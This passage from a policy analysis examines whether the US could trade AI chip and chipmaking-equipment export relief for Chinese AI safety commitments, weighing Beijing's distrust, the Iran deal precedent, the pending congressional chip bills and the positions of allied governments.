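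The Fudan paper makes a similar argument about licensed sales. It says China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access. It argues that, from Beijing's point of view, agreeing to the revenue share and American testing could amount to recognising Washington's authority over supply-chain rules. Exchanging chips for safety commitments would add a more intrusive condition, because it would govern how Chinese laboratories behave as well as how they receive their chips.

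Chinese scholars also doubt that any single deal would change American aims. Zhu Feng, dean of international studies at Nanjing University, thought the Shenzhen meeting was the friendliest of the year but said it would not change America's decision to compete strategically with China. "We need not harbor excessive illusions in this regard," he said, as quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times that the remote-access rule was hasty and that domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles" were driving American efforts to contain China's technology. Global Times belongs to the Communist Party, so it publishes views the party accepts, and scholars may be more flexible in private.

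None of these statements rules out a trade. At Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials tied progress on AI safety to relief from the controls, according to former Biden administration officials. At Busan, Beijing suspended its own restrictions in return for American concessions, though it considered the American measures illegitimate. The official position does affect the form of a deal. Beijing would find it easier to agree to parallel announcements, in which each government suspends something or takes on the same duty, than to a contract in which China accepts inspections in exchange for chips. Triolo expects neither government to acknowledge progress on controls, because both face critics at home who would call it a concession.

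If the two governments announce the trade deal and the safety commitment in parallel, and neither text mentions the other, China can break the commitment and still insist that it has not violated the trade deal. American officials would therefore want the link in writing, but Chinese officials would have good reason to keep it out.

### Chinese support for safety cooperation

Some in China favour cooperation on safety whatever happens to the controls. The Fudan authors write that China and the United States share a security interest in keeping terrorists and criminal networks from using AI to attack infrastructure or develop biological weapons. They want the two countries to build safety guardrails while they compete, and they do not make easing the controls a condition. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries might compete but could cooperate even more, and called for joint efforts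 to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to China Daily.

The same Fudan article nevertheless calls chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. It therefore favors continuing safety talks without a chip deal, but treats US decisions on chips as one sign of American intentions. It predicts phased talks on particular technical issues and considers a single sweeping relaxation unlikely.

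Beijing is much less receptive to limits on how fast AI develops. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that Beijing described an AI industry proposal for a slowdown as fearmongering. Because China is behind, a rule that slows everyone down can look like another way to preserve the American lead. In September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said more generally that the two countries should not "adopt a defensive posture towards each other" in AI.

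So the measures that would most require an American concession, such as training limits and inspections, are also the ones Beijing is most likely to see as containment. Offering chips could make these measures more worthwhile for China, but it could also confirm Beijing's suspicion, since Washington would be using its technological advantage to gain a say over Chinese AI. Holding American laboratories to the same requirements would answer part of that objection, but it would also expose their data centres.

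### The American record

Even a well-chosen concession is worth less if Washington might withdraw it. In the compliance model above, a 30 percent chance of abandonment cut the burden China would accept from 82 to 46 percent of each tranche's value. Beijing has several reasons to think the chance is at least that high.

BIS can change most of the controls without a vote in Congress. The remote-access rule took effect three days after the Commerce Department announced it. Within five months in 2025, the administration restricted the H20, promised to allow it again and claimed a share of the revenue. Four months after publishing the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS said it would not enforce it. Washington has loosened controls as well as tightened them. Beijing has seen some disappear without giving anything in return, so it may also prefer to wait for the next relaxation.

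Nvidia, which makes the chips, has also been unpredictable. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, a leading supporter of selling to China, resigned in November. His temporary replacement, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer supplying its licensed data-centre chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the decision was final. Huang returned after Trump lobbied Nvidia to bring him back. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Straits Times that this was "very reassuring" to Beijing because it showed that Trump believed in technology exports to China. But if the supply of chips depends on who runs one company, Beijing has little assurance that it will last.

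The remote-access rule, announced days before the Shenzhen summit, did more damage because Beijing thought it broke a promise. The Business Times describes a tacit understanding behind the truce that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep critical minerals flowing. American officials could answer that nobody had signed such a promise, that they had told Beijing national security controls were not negotiable, and that China had been slow to deliver rare earths. If they are right, the episode is better evidence that unwritten promises are risky than that Washington habitually breaks written ones. The written suspension of the Affiliates Rule, for example, has lasted more than a year.

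Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, told The Straits Times that China recognised that American agencies had "different practices" and was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted. He added that China still had many options. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University's Center for American Studies said Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but "retains a re-escalation switch if Washington's next chip move goes further".

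This patience rests on the belief that Trump himself wants the relationship to work and that others obstruct him. NDTV reports that the Treasury and the State Department helped draft the rule, and the secretaries of both sat beside Trump in Shenzhen. If Beijing blames the agencies, it has to doubt an agreement the Treasury negotiates, and if it relies on Trump, it has to consider what happens when he leaves office in two years. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would be no trouble while the two of them were running things. A safety commitment that required three years of tranches in return would outlast his term.

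### The Iran nuclear agreement

In 2015 China, the United States and four other powers agreed with Iran to give it relief from sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear programme. This is the best-known agreement of this kind that an American president has left. Before the main relief began in January 2016, Iran shipped out about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium, removed roughly two thirds of its centrifuges and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

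Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored the American sanctions by November. He objected especially that some of the deal's limits would expire and that it did not cover missiles. The deal was a political commitment, not a treaty, so he could leave without the Senate's consent. The European governments stayed in, but many large companies left Iran because they feared American penalties. Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then began to exceed them.

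Compliance did not protect Iran, which is the most relevant part for Beijing. The compliance model assumed that China could lower the risk of losing its benefits by keeping its promise. If a US president may leave the deal because he dislikes the terms, or because of a dispute over Taiwan, keeping the promise protects China less. Iran had also carried out its side first, which is the order that suits Washington in the model. It could not easily get its uranium back, while the United States could restore the sanctions with a decision.

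The agreement's snapback clause was lopsided too. It let the other parties restore United Nations sanctions if Iran broke its commitments, while Iran's main remedy for a US breach was to stop complying.

China would be in a stronger position than Iran was. Its restrictions on rare earths can hurt American manufacturers within months, and any chips it had received would keep working. It could also easily reverse a promise to withhold open-weight models, since a company could publish its next model the day the deal collapsed. Letting inspectors in would put China closer to Iran's position, because if the deal collapsed, American officials would still have what they had learned about Chinese data centres. Beijing should therefore be more willing to make promises it can reverse, such as withholding models, than to give inspectors access.

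### Assurances that might persuade Beijing

More American pledges would do little to reassure Beijing if a president could cancel them all. Legislation would constrain a president more, although getting Congress to pass it is a separate problem. Without a new law, the most convincing assurances are those that do not depend on Washington's goodwill.

- **Delivery before performance.** Washington could send a first tranche before China carried out anything irreversible. China would then risk less, but it could keep the chips and do nothing.
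- **An equal right to suspend.** Each government could stop performing as soon as the other did, without first proving a violation. China already has something like this in its mineral controls, and Zhao's "switch" describes it well.
- **Licences with a fixed term.** BIS could approve two years of shipments at once and state the few grounds on which it would revoke them. A later administration could still override this, but it would have to break a specific written undertaking to named companies.
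- **A list of protected controls.** The governments could write down which American rules would stay as they are and for how long, so that neither had to argue about the spirit of a summit.

Short deadlines work against all of these. China first suspended its mineral ban for a year but in November extended the suspension by only two months. VOA quotes Bonnie Glaser as saying that the new end date roughly matches the end of the tariff deal. Such a short extension lets each side punish the other quickly and leaves a Chinese company planning a data centre unsure what will happen after January.

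### Can a reversible offer attract China?

Beijing fears becoming dependent again, and American officials have given it reason to. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers addicted to American technology. Anything that makes snapback more effective for Washington, such as software written for Nvidia chips or services running on rented ones, would also make a cut-off more harmful to China.

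A made-up example shows how much this would reduce the offer's value. Suppose a year's supply of American chips is worth 100 to China. Buying them means Chinese chipmakers lose orders and experience worth 40. If Washington then cuts off the supply, China loses another 150 from the disruption.

- **With a 20 percent chance of a cut-off**, the supply is worth 100 − 40 − (0.2 × 150) = 30.
- **With a 40 percent chance**, it is worth 100 − 40 − (0.4 × 150) = 0, and Beijing should decline it.
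- **If the chips do only work that Huawei's cannot**, the loss to Chinese chipmakers is close to zero, and the supply is worth having until the chance of a cut-off reaches two thirds.

The example fits Beijing's handling of the H200. It has let in limited numbers for training, where Huawei is weakest, and kept most of the others off the mainland. A reversible offer can attract such a government, but it would take only modest quantities and make only modest concessions in return. In the 20 percent case, China should give up no more than 30 for a supply that American officials might value at 100. It might agree to publish a test report, but it is unlikely to accept inspectors in its data centres.

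HBM comes closest to overcoming this distrust because China can store it, as Chinese companies did before the 2024 control took effect. If Washington resumed sales, Beijing could build up another reserve and would need to trust each promise only until the next delivery. But the larger the reserve, the less China would lose by breaking its side of the deal, so Washington would have reason to keep deliveries close to what Huawei could use immediately.

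## Could an American president deliver the exchange at home and with allies?

In early December 2026 a president could still ease most of the controls on AI hardware without a vote in Congress. Three bills attached to the annual defence bill would take away part of that power. Easing the controls on chipmaking equipment would also depend partly on allies, because Dutch and Japanese companies make much of it and need their own governments' permission to sell advanced machines to China.

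### What a president can do alone

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president, acting through BIS, control exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The controls may serve foreign policy as well as national security, so a president could defend easing them as part of an AI safety agreement. The act has no expiry date, and it exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and consider public comments. BIS can therefore act within days, as it did with remote access in November.

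Under this law, a president could have BIS license a first batch of H200s, raise the performance thresholds or let Chinese companies rent more chips abroad. The safety agreement could be a political commitment, like the Iran nuclear deal, which would not need the two-thirds Senate vote required for a treaty.

A president has less power to make American laboratories comply with a reciprocal agreement. The act governs exports, so it gives no authority to make them admit Chinese inspectors. Showing controlled technology to a foreign visitor can count as an export, so BIS might have to license the inspections. If the laboratories did not volunteer, Congress would probably have to pass a law requiring them to admit inspectors.

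### The bills in the defence package

Congress can write a control into law so that BIS can no longer lift it, or require BIS to give notice and wait before issuing a licence. The three bills combine these methods. Their sponsors attached them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law on military policy, because it nearly always passes. The Export Control Reform Act became law as part of the NDAA for 2019.

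In July, the House passed its version of the new NDAA by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). The three chip measures had broader support, and by then the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of all of them with votes from both parties (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Tech*, 2026).

On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the bills to the final package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed sources, that he was the last lawmaker whose consent they needed. Both chambers must still pass the package. If they do not pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the bills lapse and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Trump could veto the package, but in January 2021 Congress overrode his veto of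 the NDAA.

#### Limits on chips

The best known of the three, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), would make Commerce send each proposed licence for China to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving it. Congress could stop the sale by enacting a joint resolution in that time. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that favours tighter controls, notes that Congress has reviewed arms sales this way since 1976. That comparison suggests the power would be weak. A president can veto the resolution, opponents then need two thirds of both chambers to override the veto, and Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way.

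The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) goes further and forbids licences for the strongest chips. As introduced, the ban covers chips with a total processing performance of 21,000 or more, the ceiling in BIS's January rule, and data-centre chips of 4,800 or more if they were first sold after January 1, 2026. The H200, at about 15,800, falls outside the ban because it is older. A new chip of the same speed would be banned, so Nvidia could no longer design one for China to fit just under the 21,000 ceiling.

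The ban in the Senate's defence bill lasts 18 months (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). If that period began in December 2026, it would end in June 2028, about seven months before Trump leaves office. Until then, Washington could not offer Blackwell chips in exchange for any safety commitment. It would also struggle to keep later tranches attractive as Huawei's chips improved, because it could not replace the H200 with a better chip.

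For weaker chips, Commerce would have to certify several facts about each licence. In the Senate bill as introduced, these include that the buyer will not directly or indirectly support China's armed forces or intelligence services, that American customers will not face shortages of chips or memory, and that the sale will not harm the American advantage in total computing power. None of these conditions concerns AI safety, so China keeping a safety promise would not help officials meet them.

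The condition on computing power is hard to reconcile with a large exchange. By Epoch AI's estimates, one million H200s would add about 35 percent to the computing power China is likely to have at the end of 2026. Officials could more easily certify small licences one at a time, since 10,000 chips would add only about a third of 1 percent. But critics in Congress would count the combined total.

The bill may also affect high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because its definition includes any product under entry 3A090 of the control list, and HBM is in that entry. Read literally, the bill would require the same certifications for HBM, including one that American customers have enough of it. The outright ban would not apply to HBM, because the ban covers only chips that contain processors.

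Both bills, as introduced, would cancel existing licences for China and make Commerce refuse new ones until 14 days after it gave Congress a strategy on chips and competition with China. Neither sets a deadline for the strategy, so an administration could finish it quickly if it wanted to sell, or delay it if it did not. In the Senate bill, BIS would have to wait two years after that before changing the thresholds. The final package may differ in these details, though Eastland's sources said the bills had changed little.

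Eastland adds that the act includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centres. Depending on their wording, these provisions could turn the November rule, which a president may relax, into a ban that only Congress can lift.

#### Limits on equipment, and tracking of chips

The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments, and the administration would then have to apply the controls to foreign companies. If it became law, a president could not promise Beijing that the equipment rules would stay as they are, because the act would require him to change them.

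An earlier draft would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. Under the final version, according to Eastland, they would need American permission instead, which a president could offer in the exchange. Washington could license maintenance for a few months at a time and stop if China broke its promise. This would be less risky than selling new machines, although the factories would keep producing chips in the meantime.

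The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced chips sent abroad include a way to track their location or monitor inventory. It would not forbid any sale. The requirement would make smuggling easier to detect, but it would also write into law a function that China's internet regulator has treated as a possible backdoor. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia has since announced that certain cloud companies outside the United States must adopt software that can locate its processors.

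Two other proposals are outside the three-measure package. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the export control law to some remote use of technology, which would give the November rule a firmer legal basis while still letting BIS grant licences. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* groups the SAFE Chips Act of December 2025 with OVERWATCH. For 30 months, the SAFE Chips Act would bar sales to China of chips more advanced than those China could buy when the bill was introduced. The ban would cover the H200, which Trump approved days later.

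| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Effect on an exchange |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | In the defence package, not yet law | Blackwell sales unlawful for at least 18 months; H200 and probably HBM sales harder; remote access possibly barred |
| Match Act | In the defence package, not yet law | Relief unlawful for the equipment it covers, except licensed servicing |
| Chip Security Act | In the defence package, not yet law | Sales lawful, but with tracking that Beijing may refuse |
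| Remote Access Security Act | Separate proposal | Relief still lawful under licence |
| SAFE Chips Act | Separate proposal | Chips above the H20's level, including the H200, unlawful for 30 months |

If the package becomes law, the exchange with the fewest legal obstacles would be a modest one covering small numbers of H200s, perhaps some HBM, and maintenance of older machines. Beijing has been limiting its own purchases of H200s.

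### Who supports the controls, and why

Supporters of the bills have different reasons for backing them. Tom Cotton, a Republican, backed the Senate bill to keep advanced AI away from an adversary. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who also backed it, argued that China copies exported technology and then puts American companies out of business, according to a statement from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Raja Krishnamoorthi, a senior Democrat on China policy, told Semafor's *Debatable* (2025) that the controls buy time while China cannot make advanced chips in large numbers. A Chinese promise about model testing would not address any of these concerns.

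Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, believes that strong controls should not be negotiable. In September 2022, three weeks before the first broad controls, he said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. By that reasoning, a concession would give up part of a lead that the United States needs whether or not China behaves well. Chris McGuire likewise opposes conditional sales. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, he argues that the safeguards in the January rule will not keep H200s from China's military and that Washington should ban all AI chip exports to China.

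In 2025, Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, made a commercial case for selling chips to China. He argued that Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips develop their own, and could pull ahead because they have their home market to themselves. Beijing's limits on H200 imports weaken this argument, because American permission to sell does not win back a market that Beijing is protecting for Huawei. The argument would be stronger if Huawei could already meet Chinese demand.

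Senator Todd Young, a Republican, accepts part of each argument. He told Semafor that Congress should not treat the question as all or nothing, and called for technical limits that officials review as chips improve. Such a system could accommodate easing controls in stages more easily than a fixed ban could.

Chip companies would welcome more sales to China, but they have little reason to want those sales tied to a safety agreement, since their shipments could then be stopped if a Chinese laboratory missed a test. Nvidia also has less at stake than it once did. It has told investors to expect no revenue from China, whereas ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from there, according to Eastland. The equipment makers therefore have more immediate sales to lose, and several of the most important are not American.

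Some AI developers and safety groups, who might be expected to support an exchange, want tighter controls. Anthropic has argued that a larger American lead would leave more time for safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, supports the OVERWATCH Act, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. A president who wanted to trade chip sales for safety commitments would therefore have to persuade groups that want the commitments but oppose the sales, as well as groups that want to sell chips without requiring any commitments.

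### Bessent and Lutnick

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the AI talks with China, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department issues the export licences. On November 13 Bessent complained on CNBC that Commerce had delayed action against Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that investigators suspect of helping Chinese customers obtain restricted Nvidia chips. He said Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, but that Commerce "has the pen".

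Bessent said Trump had made clear that China should receive no Nvidia chips above the H100, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). But Trump had approved the H200, which has more and faster memory than the H100. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably have wondered which policy was in force.

Trump declined to choose between Bessent and Lutnick. He said Lutnick "might have delayed" the listing to avoid a "blow-up with China", and that he would not dismiss him, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*. But Bessent won the dispute over remote access. The Los Angeles Times calls the November rule a defeat for Lutnick and reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also wanted a stricter policy than he did.

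The two men differ less over the principle of selling chips than this quarrel suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Echoing Trump's sentiments* reports that in November 2025 Bessent called Blackwell chips the "crown jewel" but said the United States might sell them to China once Nvidia had several better products, which he thought might take 12 or 24 months. Bessent might therefore accept sales of older chips as part of a bargain, though he has kept them out of the AI talks so far.

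The episode matters more for how an exchange would run. If Treasury decided that China had met a condition and Commerce delayed the licence, Beijing would see the delay as an American breach. If Treasury found a violation, Commerce might be just as slow to stop shipments. The White House can overrule either department, but Bessent needed months to get his way on remote access, which is too long for quarterly tranches.

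### The Nvidia scandal

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials suspect of spying for China. China denies the spying allegations. Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick* reports that Megaspeed bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips and that the Justice Department is investigating whether it violated export controls. Megaspeed says there is no evidence that it illegally shipped advanced chips into China.

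Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days later. Its investigation continues, and the company is creating a chief compliance officer post, according to TheWrap's *Jensen Huang Returns as Nvidia CEO After Scandal-Plagued Exit*. Trump, who had lobbied for Huang's return, said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

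The chip bills were already heading for the Senate's defence bill in July, before the scandal, but the scandal weakened their main opponent while negotiators were settling the final text. In 2025 the Senate had passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on AI chips, but Nvidia and the White House got it removed from that year's NDAA. This time the bills survived. After Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, urged Congress to "act quickly" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA*, 2026).

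It would also make a later concession harder to defend. When the administration allowed H20 sales in 2025, Republican Senator John Kennedy told Semafor he suspected that "some CEOs talked the president into it" (*Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule*, 2025). If Trump now approved a million H200s, opponents would ask whether he had done it to improve safety or to help Huang, and he would find that hard to answer if China's promise were weak or unverifiable.

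### The next Congress

Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and take control in January, according to MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*. They are already investigating Nvidia's sales to China and the licences for them. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal have told Lutnick to preserve his department's records. Lutnick has reportedly agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on December 10. Once Democrats chair the committees, they can issue subpoenas without Republican help.

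The change of control is unlikely to make Congress friendlier to the exchange. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leaders, Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, all favour new limits on chip sales, according to VOA's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*. If the bills lapse in January, Democrats could reintroduce them, though they would still need many Republican votes to override a veto.

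Congress could write the exchange into law instead. For example, it could ban advanced chip sales but let the president waive the ban for a fixed quantity whenever he certified that China had kept a specified commitment. The Tiananmen restrictions on satellites worked similarly. Such a law would reassure Beijing more than a president's word. But the Senate's OVERWATCH bill has no such waiver, and a Congress investigating the last set of licences has little reason to add one.

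### What the allies control

The Netherlands controls exports of the machines China most lacks. ASML is the only company that makes EUV lithography tools, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to ship one to China. Since September 2023 the government has also required licences to export advanced immersion DUV tools. Even if BIS dropped every American restriction on this equipment, ASML would still need a Dutch licence to export it to China.

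In Japan, Tokyo Electron makes machines that coat wafers with the light-sensitive material that lithography tools expose, and Nikon makes DUV lithography tools. In July 2023 Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. A Chinese factory needs many of these machines to work together, so a Dutch licence for a lithography tool would achieve much less if Japan refused to license the equipment used with it.

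South Korea's position is different because it matters mainly as a supplier of memory. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Micron, an American company, makes most of the rest. The US rule of December 2024 covers Korean HBM because the factories use American technology, so Washington could lift that restriction alone. But it could not order the Korean companies to sell. To supply China, they would have to divert HBM from customers such as Nvidia or build more capacity for a market that Washington might close again.

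The Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments would judge an exchange differently. ASML and Tokyo Electron would gain sales from looser equipment controls. South Korean memory makers could profit from selling HBM to Huawei but would suffer if CXMT used better equipment to compete with them. Seoul might therefore welcome looser controls on HBM but oppose looser controls on equipment. All three governments would be affected by a bargain they had not negotiated, and a safety commitment that China made only to Washington might not protect them.

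Allied agreement takes time. The Dutch and Japanese rules took effect nine to eleven months after the first broad American controls. Loosening could be quicker because companies would be asking for it, but the Match Act would have American diplomats pressing the same governments to tighten their controls. A president who then asked them to loosen would have to explain why the security concerns had changed.

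Washington would need its allies again if China broke its promise. The Dutch and Japanese governments would have to stop their companies from shipping machines and sending engineers to China, or face American rules that forced the companies to comply. Beijing could threaten to withhold rare earths from whichever government moved first. The United States and its allies would therefore need to agree, before any equipment deal, on what counts as a violation and who stops which shipments.
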